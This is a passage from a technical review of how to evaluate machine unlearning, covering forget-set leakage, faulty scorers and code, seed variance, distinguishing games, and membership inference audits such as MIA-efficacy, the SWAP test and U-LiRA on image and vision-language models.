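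The threshold of 15 points suits a forget set of 100 questions, where it is about three standard errors, but it would be wrong to apply it everywhere. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mirlach and colleagues, an advantage of less than six points was enough to show clearly that the original model had learned its forget set, because with about 5,000 forget images the standard error is only a third of a point.

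MMBench, a popular test for these models, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with the answer options in a different order. A random split of 1,000 rows put a copy of about half the forget questions in the retain set. The retrained model would then have trained on questions it was never supposed to see.

The second condition is that the scorer can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Some evaluations use a lenient rule that accepts a reply if the correct option's letter appears anywhere in it. Khan and colleagues tested this rule on a base model without including the options in the prompt. The model scored 87% when the rule looked for the correct letters and 84% when it looked for wrong letters from the same questions. On the fine-tuned models, the rule reduced the original model's advantage on the MMBench forget set from 18 points to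 4, and eliminated it on a second benchmark, ScienceQA. An evaluator relying on this rule would have concluded that the models had never memorised the questions.

The third condition is that the training code is correct. Khan and colleagues deliberately put errors into a working program. With the correct code, training raised accuracy on the forget questions by 31 points more than on unseen questions. This extra gain was 2 points when the program made only one pass over the data, and zero when it computed the loss over the question and image as well as the answer. Both faulty runs finished without an error message.

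Such faults also occur in published code. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) reports one in the reference program for selective synaptic dampening (SSD). It distorted the estimates of which weights matter and made a deterministic method give different results each time it ran. After the fault was corrected, with the method's settings unchanged, the standard deviation of forget accuracy across original models rose from roughly 0.3 points to 21 in tests on forgetting whole classes.

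### How many models to train

The results of an unlearning experiment vary by chance because of randomness in training the original model, unlearning and retraining. Any gap between an unlearned model and a retrained one should therefore be compared with the spread among retrained models. For example, five retrained age classifiers might get 85.1%, 85.4%, 85.4%, 85.9% and 86.2% of the forget set right, with a mean of 85.6% and a standard deviation of 0.44 points. If such scores follow a normal distribution, a sixth retrained model would come within 1.3 points of that mean 95% of the time. An unlearned model that gets 86.5% right would fall within that range, while fine-tuning's 93.6% in the NeurIPS competition would be far outside it.

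One retrained model gives no estimate of how much retrained models vary, and two give a very poor one. The 95% range for the next model extends about 15.6 standard deviations either side of the mean with two models, 3.0 with five, and 2.4 with ten.

Researchers often account for chance by running an unlearning method several times on a single original model. Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 original models for each of their image classification tasks and ran each method ten times on every one. With I original models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

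Var = (1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

where σ²_train is the variance due to the original model's seed and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the unlearning run. Increasing J shrinks only the second term. The table gives average results for forgetting whole classes of CIFAR-100 and of a version with 20 broader classes. The variances are in squared percentage points of forget accuracy. UNSIR is a method that damages the model's performance on the forgotten class and then repairs the rest.

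| Method | Variance from training | Variance from unlearning | Original models needed for a 95% interval of ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, corrected | 455.2 | 0.0 | 1,749 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 184 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 12 |
| Random relabelling | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |

For UNSIR, ten runs on one original model give an average with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, while one run on each of ten original models gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Testing on only one original model is even more misleading for SSD, because repeated runs all agree. This looks like precision but doesn't show how the method would do on another model.

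Nobody can read a general number of seeds off this table. The averages conceal large differences between classes, and the right number depends on the method. An auditor can estimate the two variances in a small pilot and then choose

J = √( (σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) · (cost of training / cost of unlearning) )

rounded up. If the variances are equal and training costs five times as much as unlearning, three unlearning runs per original model are the best use of the budget. According to Lanyon and colleagues, the spread among retrained models was typically smaller than the spread due to the original model's seed. A provider with one deployed model may care only about that model, in which case many original models are unnecessary. A claim about the method in general needs them.

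Retraining many times is expensive, and the NeurIPS competition needed special designs to keep the computation down.

### What to compare

The most direct comparison is the distance between the unlearned and retrained models' weights, but it is close to useless for networks trained from scratch, whose weights vary so much with the seed. Networks can also have different weights and compute exactly the same function. Take a tiny network with two hidden units:

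f(x) = 2·g(3x) + 5·g(−x)

Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, whose input weights are (3, −1) and output weights are (2, 5). Swapping the hidden units changes the full list of weights from (3, −1, 2, 5) to (−1, 3, 5, 2). Every output stays the same, yet the distance between the two lists is √50, or about 7.1. The units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in 512! ways. A large distance from the retrained model's weights therefore doesn't show a failure to unlearn, and a small one may only mean that the two models started from the same random weights.

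Comparing outputs avoids this problem. For each forget example, the auditor takes the probabilities p from the unlearned model and q from the retrained model and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½·KL(p ‖ m) + ½·KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2 and KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p·ln(p/m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and about 0.69 when no class gets probability from both. With two classes, if the unlearned model gives the correct one a probability of 99% and the retrained model gives it 55%, the divergence is about 0.17. An average over the forget set can hide a few people whose data remains strongly memorized, and the divergence doesn't measure anything inside the network.

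The auditor can also compare results on individual examples, using models trained with many different seeds. A photograph deserves attention if nine of ten unlearned models classify it correctly but only two of ten retrained models do. Among a thousand photographs, some will show large differences by chance, so the auditor should also split the retrained models into two groups and count how many photographs show equally large differences between those groups. The same procedure works with the probability each model assigns to the correct class in place of whether its answer is correct.

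Activation distance measures how far apart two models' internal activations are on the same inputs. It compares units by position, so, like weight distance, it changes when a model's units are reordered. Khan and colleagues could use it because their models shared one frozen base, which keeps the units roughly aligned.

### Results from 234 unlearned models

After correcting the data, scorer and code, Khan and colleagues applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates to three vision-language models on two benchmarks. They excluded one combination that had failed the data check and produced 234 unlearned models. To measure each model's distance from the retrained model, they added the difference in forget accuracy to the difference in retain accuracy. This distance is zero when both accuracies match and at most 2.

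The learning rate mattered as much as the method. Most methods hardly changed the model at the smallest rate, but at the largest, five of the six pushed forget accuracy far below the retrained model's and lowered retain accuracy too. Random relabelling always had the lowest average forget accuracy on the main model, LLaVA. At the largest rate it was also the farthest from the retrained model, with a distance of 1.49 on MMBench. On that benchmark, ranking the six methods from lowest to highest forget accuracy also ranked them from farthest to closest to the retrained model. If a paper tests each method at only one learning rate, almost any method can therefore come out best, depending on the rate chosen.

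In 64 of the 234 models, retain accuracy fell below 70%. Khan and colleagues compared the other 170 with the original model, to see whether unlearning had done better than leaving the model alone:

| Distance from the retrained model | Unlearned models closer than the original, out of 170 |
|---|---|
| Forget and retain accuracy | 132 |
| Predicted probabilities on the forget set | 65 |
| Activations on the forget set | 11 |

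Most methods moved the model's accuracies closer to the retrained model's but moved its internal activations further away. This doesn't prove that the models retained the forgotten data, because larger edits tend to increase activation distance whatever they do. The audit also used only one retrained model for each combination, so it couldn't measure how much retrained models vary between seeds.

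A separate test found more direct signs of retained knowledge. The original models had mostly memorised questions with the answer options in one order, so Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA again with the options in several orders and applied unlearning to the resulting models. They then looked at ScienceQA forget questions that the unlearned models got wrong in the usual order. The models got 25% of these right in every other order, including one they had never trained on, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On MMBench the difference was small, 9% against 7%.

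### Objections to the retrained model as the standard

A model retrained without the forget set is not influenced by it, but may still contain the same information. Khan and colleagues' retrained models answered 77% to 85% of the forget questions correctly, partly because they could infer the answers from the retained data. If a withdrawn user has a twin in the retain set, a retrained model may recognise that user's features very well. *Position* (2026), an argument about terminology in language-model research, accepts this and proposes reserving the term "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified data. Under this definition, removing a piece of knowledge is a different goal with its own tests. The definition works well when a user wants their data's influence removed, but not when a provider wants a model to lose a dangerous ability.

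The standard also depends on one training recipe. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024) note that retraining leaves indirect influences, such as settings that the provider tuned before removing the data. A learning rate probably carries very little information about any one person, but an auditor who wants to exclude even that would have to repeat the tuning on the retain set. Grimes and colleagues also point out that retraining doesn't guarantee privacy, because someone who saved the original model's outputs can compare them with the new model's and may learn whose data the provider removed.

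The problem is harder for language models because they train in stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each resulting model. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the forgotten responses by 7.9 when the forget set came first in training, but by only 0.2 when it came last.

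They also proved a result for linear regression. Let Δ₀ be the difference in weights between two models that trained on the same data in opposite orders. After t steps of gradient ascent on the forget set, the difference is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k)·XᵀX

where I is the identity matrix, η the step size, k the number of forget examples and X the matrix of their inputs. Any part of the difference that lies along the forget examples grows exponentially. If it grows by 10% per step, it is about 117 times larger after 50 steps. The two models' predictions diverge too, so both can't stay close to the same retrained model.

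Yu and colleagues conclude that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed goal for methods that only use gradients from the forget set. An auditor could give each model its own reference by retraining in the original order, but in the linear case this wouldn't help for long, because the two references would stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models kept diverging. Still, their theorem is better evidence against those methods than against using a retrained model as the standard, since it shows that the methods can't reliably meet that standard. It doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set.

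### Asking an adversary to tell the models apart

Brimhall and colleagues replace the choice of a distance with a game, borrowed from the way cryptographers define secure encryption. A challenger runs the training and unlearning, and an adversary tries to catch the unlearned model:

1. The adversary chooses the training data.
2. The challenger trains the original model and hands it over, along with the training and unlearning methods.
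3. The adversary chooses the forget set.
4. The challenger produces an unlearned model and a retrained model, which the paper calls a mirror model, and presents them in random order.
5. The adversary guesses which is which.

A method passes if no efficient adversary can win more than half the time, apart from a negligible margin. The adversary sees the models' weights in one version of the game and can only query the models in the other.

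Brimhall and colleagues ran the game with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One of their adversaries used a simple membership inference score. The other added a little noise to each forget image and measured how far a candidate's predictions diverged from the original model's. Unlearned models usually stayed much closer to the original than retrained models did, so this adversary could usually tell the two apart.

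The tests covered Bad Teacher, SSD, a certified method for deep networks, and amnesiac unlearning, which tries to reverse the training updates that involved the forget set. Each setting had 128 trials with different random forget sets. The adversary won more than 60% of the time at every forget-set size, and more often as the size grew. It always won when the forget set was a whole class. It also always won against the certified method with 1,000 forget images, at every noise level tested. A certificate limits how much the unlearned and retrained models can differ, but the limit may be loose enough for an adversary to distinguish them.

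A deterministic unlearning method can't pass even in principle, because the adversary can run it on the original model and see which candidate matches the result exactly. SSD, amnesiac unlearning and the certified method all fail for this reason.

Losing the game doesn't prove that a model retained anything about the forget set, though. Suppose a provider retrains from scratch and then changes the last digit of one weight to 7. The forget set has no influence on the model, but an adversary who knows about the digit will win about 95% of the time. The (ε, δ) definition has the same weakness. About a tenth of ordinary retrained models would have a 7 in that position, so with a negligible δ, ε would have to be at least ln 10, or about 2.3.

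The adversary also has the original model and the full training data, and an outsider rarely has either. Brimhall and colleagues suggest weaker versions that withhold the original model or tolerate a limited success rate. Withholding the original model seems more useful for a privacy audit, provided that the provider has deleted it and nobody outside has kept a copy.

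## Membership inference with one rule for all examples

Most unlearning papers test for membership with a population attack, which applies a single rule to all examples. Building the rule takes little compute, and many versions require no models beyond the unlearned one. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions, which differ mainly in the data the auditor uses to train the rule.

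### Training the attack on half the forget set

One version comes from *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), the paper that introduced SCRUB. It has five steps:

1. Collect as many test examples as there are forget examples, from the same kind of data.
2. Split both sets at random into halves.
3. Run the unlearned model on the first half of each set and record its loss on every example. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class.
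4. Train a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, to tell forgotten examples from unseen ones by their loss.
5. Apply the classifier to the remaining halves and count how often it is right.

Hayes and colleagues used this attack to test the unlearning of 200 images from one class in ResNet-18 models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10. Without any unlearning, the attack was right more than 85% of the time. After SCRUB or a sparsity-based method, it was right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

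Those figures are averages over 5,120 models. An auditor with only one model would score the attack on 100 forgotten and 100 unseen images, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A result of 56% could then be due to guessing.

### MIA-efficacy

The other common version never trains on the forget set. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives a clear recipe. The auditor takes equal numbers of retain and test examples, labels them members and non-members, and trains a support vector classifier on the model's confidence in each. The auditor then applies this classifier to the forget set and computes

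MIA-efficacy = (forget examples classified as non-members) / (all forget examples)

*Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* uses the same attack but reports the share classified as members, so an efficacy of 13% appears there as 87%.

It is tempting to assume that a perfect method would score 100%. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) measured the score for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including a retrained model:

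| Model | MIA-efficacy, random 10% forgotten (%) | MIA-efficacy, one class forgotten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 13.12 | 100.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 14.97 | 75.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.04 | 94.03 |

With a random forget set, the attack mistook about 87% of the forget images for training data, although the retrained model had never trained on them. The retrained model gets 94% of test images right and is probably about as confident on most of them as on its training images, so the classifier has little basis for telling them apart. If a higher score were always better, fine-tuning would beat retraining in the first column. *Model Sparsity* avoids that conclusion by ranking methods by their distance from the retrained model, though it also describes a higher score as a sign that less information remains.

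Later papers have often adopted the second reading without the first. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway* treats a higher score as a sign of more complete removal. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) concludes from a score of 0.99 that its method effectively removes the information about the forget set. That score would be close to ideal for a forget set made up of a whole class, but would indicate severe over-unlearning for a random sample of CIFAR-10.

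The score can also be unstable. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) tried five versions of the attack and varied the ratio of retain to test examples in the attack's training data. While the ratio stayed close to one, adding or removing a few examples could move the score to 0 or 1 for the version based on correct answers, and to any value in between for the other four. A likely reason is that the two groups' outputs overlap so much that the classifier does best by giving nearly every example the majority label, and near a ratio of one a few examples can change which label that is. Auditors should therefore fix the ratio in advance and repeat the attack on several random samples.

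### How to read the result

An attack may fail because it is poor, even if the model still remembers the data. Suppose that after unlearning, half of the forgotten photographs have a loss of 0.1, because the model still remembers them, and the other half have a loss of 1.1, because the method damaged the model's performance on them. Every unseen photograph has a loss of 0.6. The losses separate the two sets perfectly, but both sets have an average loss of 0.6, so a logistic regression on the loss alone would do no better than guessing. Real losses are less tidy, but the example shows how memory of some users' data and over-unlearning of others' can cancel out in a population attack.

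A score below 50% isn't necessarily reassuring either. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) says that a lower AUC indicates a weaker membership signal and that 0.50 corresponds to random guessing, but the first statement is true only above 0.50. An attack with an AUC of 0.30 ranks forgotten examples below unseen ones 70% of the time, so reversing its ranking gives an AUC of 0.70. This can happen after over-unlearning, when forgotten examples have unusually high losses and the attack uses low loss as a sign that an example was in the training data.

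SCRUB pushes the error on the forget set as high as it can, so for privacy *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* adds a step called rewinding. The provider saves the model after every pass, measures the final model's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set, and goes back to the saved model whose forget error is closest to that figure. The stopping point also matters for attack scores. In one experiment with SCRUB, Tsiolakis and colleagues found that the attack's accuracy dropped to 50% as soon as unlearning began, then rose slightly as unlearning continued.

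An attack can also succeed for reasons unrelated to training. If the forget set is all cats and the test set covers ten classes, the attack may work only because cats are harder to recognise. Hayes and colleagues avoided this by drawing both sets from the same class, but matching on class isn't always enough. The withdrawn users' photographs in the NeurIPS competition were unusually hard, and the retrained age classifier got only 85.6% of them right. Suppose it got 96.43% of other unseen photographs right, as the original model did. A rule that assigns a photograph to the forget set whenever the model gets it wrong would then be right on 14.4% of the forget set and 96.43% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 55.4%. This is better than guessing, even though the retrained model never trained on the withdrawn users' data.

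The usual remedy is calibration, which means running the same attack on a retrained model and comparing the scores. Some researchers train a new attack on each model. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a "fixed-model audit", which trains the attack once, on the retrained model's outputs for the retain and test sets, and applies it unchanged to the unlearned models. Either way, the target is the retrained model's score, whether high or low. In the *Model Sparsity* experiment, the retrained model's MIA-efficacy had a standard deviation of only 0.14 points over ten trials with random forget sets, so fine-tuning's gap of 1.85 points is unlikely to be chance.

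Auditors and attackers also interpret scores differently. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that auditors usually assume a powerful adversary, often with access to the model's weights, and hope the attack fails. Papers about real attacks usually assume the adversary can only query the model, and present a high success rate as evidence of a privacy risk. A low score from a query-only attack is weaker evidence of removal than the same score from a more powerful attack.

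### A game in which retraining scores zero

Calibration corrects an attack's bias after the fact. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, instead designed a score that a retrained model is guaranteed to pass. Like Brimhall and colleagues, they use a game, but their adversary has to tell forgotten examples from unseen ones, while Brimhall and colleagues' adversary has to tell two models apart.

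The game starts with a random split of the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. The challenger trains an original model on the retain and forget sets and then unlearns the forget set. The adversary, who doesn't know the split, receives the unlearned model and examples drawn either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and has to guess which.

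For a split s, let f(s) be the probability that the adversary answers "forgotten" when the examples come from the forget set, and t(s) the probability of the same answer when they come from the test set. The adversary's advantage is

Adv = | average over all splits s of [f(s) − t(s)] |

An advantage of 0 means the adversary learns nothing, and an advantage of 1 means it is always right or, because of the absolute value, always wrong. Tu and colleagues define Unlearning Quality as one minus the largest advantage any efficient adversary can achieve.

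They prove that every adversary has an advantage of exactly zero against retraining. For each split s, consider its twin s′, which has the same retain set but exchanges the forget and test sets. Retraining only uses the retain set, so it produces the same distribution of models for both splits. The examples that were forgotten in s are unseen in s′, and the reverse, which means that f(s′) = t(s) and t(s′) = f(s). Adding the two differences gives

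[f(s) − t(s)] + [f(s′) − t(s′)] = [f(s) − t(s)] + [t(s) − f(s)] = 0

Every split has exactly one counterpart with the forget and test sets swapped, so the average over all splits is zero. An adversary may be strongly biased about certain photographs, but the bias cancels because each photograph is in the forget set as often as it is in the test set.

### The SWAP test

Nobody can train models for every possible split. The SWAP test uses just one split and its twin, and computes

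Adv(SWAP) = ½ · | [f(s) − t(s)] + [f(s′) − t(s′)] |

The cancellation above works within each pair, so a retrained model still scores zero. Two randomly chosen splits wouldn't have this property, because some photographs could be in the forget set both times and others in the test set both times. An adversary could then memorise which were which and win without looking at the model. Tu and colleagues prove that such an adversary can reach an advantage of 1 even against retraining.

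They illustrate the test with six examples, which could be six photographs. The attack estimates the probability that each one is from the forget set, and answers "forgotten" at 0.5 or above. These are its estimates for a retrained model that never trained on any of them:

| Photograph | Attack's estimate | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | forgotten |
| 2 | 0.4 | unseen |
| 3 | 0.3 | unseen |
| 4 | 0.1 | unseen |
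| 5 | 0.6 | forgotten |
| 6 | 0.8 | forgotten |

Suppose photographs 4, 5 and 6 are the forget set and 1, 2 and 3 are the test set. The attack is right about four of the six, an accuracy of 67%, so an auditor might conclude that the model had retained something about the forgotten photographs. Here f − t is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. After the swap, 1, 2 and 3 are the forget set. The retrained model and the attack's answers stay the same, but only two of the six answers are right, and f − t is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The two differences average to zero, which is the correct result for a retrained model.

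Now take two imperfect unlearning methods. Method X leaves enough of a trace to raise the attack's estimate by 0.1 for every forgotten photograph, and method Y raises it by 0.2:

| Method | f − t when 4, 5 and 6 are forgotten | f − t when 1, 2 and 3 are forgotten | SWAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| X | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Y | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When photographs 4, 5 and 6 are forgotten, all three methods score 67%, because none of the higher estimates crosses the cut-off. Simple calibration, which subtracts the retrained model's score from the others', would therefore give zero. The swap reveals the difference because photograph 2 starts close enough to the cut-off to cross it.

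For the second half of the SWAP test, the auditor has to train another original model on the retain and test sets, then unlearn the test set from it. The auditor is therefore testing an unlearning method, and can't run the test on a deployed model alone. A provider who has already unlearned some users' photographs could use it to check the method, but would still need other evidence about the model itself.

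The theorem also assumes that the adversary doesn't know which examples were forgotten, so it doesn't cover the attack that trains on half the forget set. If the forgotten photographs are harder than the test photographs, that attack can learn to associate high losses with forgetting, and after the swap it can learn the opposite. It then does better than guessing both times, even against a retrained model, so the two results add up instead of cancelling. An auditor using this attack still has to compare its score on the audited model with its score on a retrained one.

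### What the SWAP test found

Tu and colleagues applied the test to ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They reserved half the data for the shadow models that some attacks need, and forgot 10% of the training set. Their attacks judge one example at a time, using correctness, confidence, a form of entropy or a classifier trained on shadow models. For comparison, they also computed an ordinary attack AUC between the forget and test sets, without a swap:

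| Method | Unlearning Quality | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.574 | 0.753 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.628 | 0.701 |
| SalUn | 0.689 | 0.732 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.709 | 0.675 |
| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | 0.888 | 0.756 |
| Retraining | 0.993 | 0.512 |

Retraining scores close to perfect on both measures, as it should. The two measures give opposite results for SSD, which has the highest Unlearning Quality of the approximate methods but also the AUC furthest from 0.5. Tu and colleagues cite SSD's high Quality in support of their measure because SSD was the most recent method they tested, but a method's age is poor evidence of how well it works.

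The AUC gives some reason to doubt SSD's score. If an attack has an AUC of a, at least one cut-off must give a difference f − t of 1 − √(2(1 − a)) or more. For SSD this minimum is 0.30, while its Unlearning Quality implies an advantage of only 0.11. The AUC doesn't correct for bias, but the retrained model's AUC of 0.512 suggests there was little to correct. It seems more likely that the attacks in the SWAP test used poorly placed cut-offs for SSD. Swapping removes an attack's bias but doesn't make the attack stronger. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness when they explain why a model with no unlearning still gets 0.587.

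The ranking was mostly stable across changes in the dataset, its size, the share of data forgotten and the network. SSD usually came first, but with 40% of the training data forgotten it fell behind Fisher forgetting and SalUn. Scores were higher on MNIST, an easy benchmark of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10, and most were lower on CIFAR-100.

Tu and colleagues also prove that a certified method with a small ε limits the advantage. They checked this with a certified method for linear models that distinguish handwritten threes from eights. The measured advantage fell from 0.010 at ε = 0.8 to 0.003 at ε = 0.3, compared with 0.002 for retraining. The theorem's upper bounds at those values are 0.76 and 0.30, so the bound holds but is very loose. Above an ε of about 1.1, it no longer limits the advantage.

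### Whether cheap attacks rank methods correctly

Researchers often want to know which of two methods is better, and an attack could underestimate the leakage from both and still rank them correctly. Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) defend simple attacks on these grounds in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*. They tested 360 combinations of methods, networks, datasets and forget sets, and considered that stronger attacks would take an unreasonable amount of computation. They cite Hayes and colleagues, who found that their population attack ranked unlearning methods in a similar order to a per-example attack.

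Chen and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. They compared SalUn with SFR-on, another gradient-based method, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Their forget sets were one whole class and random samples of 5%, 10% and 50%. For many attacks, they measured the gap between the attack's accuracy on each unlearned model and its accuracy on the retrained model. Under the attacks that performed best, SFR-on was generally closer to retraining for the single class and the 5% and 10% samples, and SalUn was closer for the 50% sample. Other attacks reversed this order.

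Chen and colleagues also checked the attacks themselves. The forget set is training data for the original model and unseen data for the retrained one, so a good attack should call it "member" in the first case and "non-member" in the second. These are some of the results, where 50% is again guessing:

| Attack | Accuracy, one class forgotten (%) | Accuracy, random 10% forgotten (%) |
|---|---|---|
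| BlindMI One-class (compares examples with known non-members) | 91.2 | 89.2 |
| LiRA (likelihood ratio from shadow models) | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Merlin (adds noise to the input and measures the change in loss) | 87.0 | 50.5 |
| Quantile (sets a cut-off for each example) | 39.6 | 81.6 |

Merlin is useful on the single class but useless on the random sample. The quantile attack works well on the random sample but does worse than guessing on the single class. An attack that can't distinguish the original model from the retrained one can't meaningfully rank unlearning methods. Testing whether it can takes little compute once a retrained model exists, and this test should come before any comparison of methods.

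The paper by Dine and colleagues contains further evidence against its own position. Its attack score is the share of forget images classified as training data, and it treats lower as better. With 10% of CIFAR-10 forgotten at random, the retrained model scores 84%. Dine and colleagues combined random relabelling with three ways of choosing which weights to update, called AND, PROB and F:

| Method | Attack score (%) | Distance from the retrained model's score (points) | Accuracy gap (points) |
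|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 89 | 5 | 4.62 |
| With F | 77 | 7 | 0.41 |
| With PROB | 76 | 8 | 0.45 |
| With AND | 69 | 15 | 2.30 |

If a lower attack score is better, AND is the best method and plain relabelling the worst. Ranking by distance from the retrained model reverses the order. The differences among the three closest methods are small compared with the variation between runs, but AND is clearly the furthest away. F and PROB do better on the accuracy gap, so the additions may well be useful, but the lower attack scores aren't good evidence for that.

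Dine and colleagues found a more extreme case when they added AND to NegGrad+, a variant of gradient ascent. On SVHN, a benchmark of house numbers, the attack score fell to 54%, the lowest in that comparison. The model's accuracy on the forget set was 46 points below the retrained model's, and its test accuracy dropped to 76%. They accept that gradient ascent "deludes" basic attacks, and recommend using NegGrad+ for only one or two passes.

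Hayes and colleagues claim less than Dine and colleagues infer from their work. They write that one "may" be able to infer the relative quality of two methods from an attack that takes less compute. Their comparison covered one dataset and forget sets from one class, and they chose the strongest of several population attacks, which trains directly on forgotten and unseen examples. Dine and colleagues used a different kind of classifier, trained to recognise training data in general, so the agreement Hayes and colleagues found may not carry over. Chen and colleagues compared only two unlearning methods, and if those are almost equally good, some of the reversals could be due to chance.

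A single-rule attack can probably separate methods that differ greatly, provided that it passes the check on the original and retrained models and that methods are judged by how closely their scores match the retrained model's. It is a poor way to choose between methods with similar scores, or to judge methods that work mainly by lowering the model's confidence on the forget set. Even the top-ranked method may not have removed the data. SCRUB and the sparsity-based method did best under both of the attacks that Hayes and colleagues compared, but the per-example attack was still right more than 70% of the time.

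## Membership inference tailored to each example

U-LiRA, the per-example attack that beat the population attack in Hayes and colleagues' comparison, adapts the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to unlearning. A population attack tests whether the model is unusually confident about a photograph, while U-LiRA compares the model's confidence with that of models that trained on the photograph and then unlearned it, and with that of models that never trained on it, to see which it resembles more. The auditor has to train many extra models to find out how confident models are in each case.

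### Why one rule doesn't fit every example

A face classifier will probably have high confidence on a sharp portrait of a typical 30-year-old even if it never trained on that portrait. Its confidence will be much lower on a blurred photograph of a 60-year-old who looks 45, unless it memorised that photograph. High confidence is therefore weak evidence of membership for the portrait and strong evidence for the blurred photograph.

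Attackers usually put confidence on a logit scale, which spreads out the values near 100%. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, the score is

φ(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 50% gives a score of 0, 82% gives 1.5, 95% gives 3 and 99.3% gives 5. Suppose two photographs have these average scores, and that individual models vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1:

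| Photograph | Average score, never seen | Average score, trained on and unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Easy | 5.0 | 6.5 |

An attacker who sets a separate cut-off for each photograph, halfway between its two averages, is right 77% of the time on each. An attacker who uses the best single cut-off for the pair is right only about 64% of the time, because a cut-off that suits one photograph is nearly useless on the other.

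Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) found a real case of this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They trained a ResNet on half of CIFAR-10 and ran an attack that labels an example a member if its loss is below a threshold. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of examples with the lowest losses, where its predictions should have been most reliable. Its overall accuracy came from identifying non-members by their high losses. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also reports that setting a separate threshold for each example makes membership inference much stronger.

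Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks with the same average accuracy. One always identifies a known 0.1% of users and guesses on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Only the first seriously threatens anyone, so the researchers recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. For unlearning, this is the share of forgotten examples that the attack catches while wrongly flagging, say, 1% of unseen ones. An auditor can also convert these two rates into a lower bound on ε.

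### How U-LiRA works

Carlini and colleagues introduced LiRA, which treats membership inference as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model was trained on a given example and that it was not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at any given false positive rate compares how probable the observed model is under each hypothesis. Nobody can compute that probability for a whole network's weights, so LiRA uses only the network's score on the example.

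For ordinary training, the two hypotheses are that the model trained on the example and that it didn't. Hayes and colleagues replaced the first with the hypothesis that the model trained on the example and then unlearned it. Their procedure for one example is:

1. Draw a training set that includes the example, from the same kind of data as the provider's.
2. Train a shadow model on it and unlearn the example with the method under audit.
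3. Train another shadow model on the same data without the example.
4. Record the logit score of both models on the example.
5. Repeat many times, then fit one Gaussian curve to the scores from the unlearned models and another to the scores from the models that never saw the example.
6. Record the audited model's score, s, and compare the heights of the two curves at s.

With means μᵤ and μₙ and standard deviations σᵤ and σₙ for the unlearned and never-seen scores, the likelihood ratio and the membership probability are

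Λ = N(s; μᵤ, σᵤ²) / N(s; μₙ, σₙ²)

membership probability = Λ / (1 + Λ)

where N is the height of the Gaussian curve. The attack answers "forgotten" if the membership probability is above one half.

Take the hard photograph from the table, and suppose the audited model gives it a score of 2.8. Because the two standard deviations are both 1, the log of the ratio is

ln Λ = ½·(2.8 − 1.5)² − ½·(2.8 − 3.0)² = 0.845 − 0.020 = 0.825

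This makes Λ about 2.28 and the membership probability about 0.70. A typical unlearned model gives the correct age group a probability of 95%, compared with 82% for a typical model that never saw the photograph. Both label the photograph correctly, so forget accuracy would usually show no difference between them.

If unlearning works perfectly, the two curves coincide and the membership probability is one half whatever the score. U-LiRA also detects over-unlearning. If the unlearned models had an average score of −1 on this photograph, a low score would be evidence that the model had unlearned it. In a population attack, remembering one user's photograph and over-unlearning another's can cancel out. U-LiRA avoids this because each photograph has its own pair of curves.

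### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Running the procedure separately for every example would take far too many models, so Hayes and colleagues used each model for many examples. They trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. From each model they unlearned 40 different forget sets of 200 images, all from one class. They split the resulting 10,240 unlearned models equally into shadow models and models to attack. For each of the class's 5,000 images, they could then find 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

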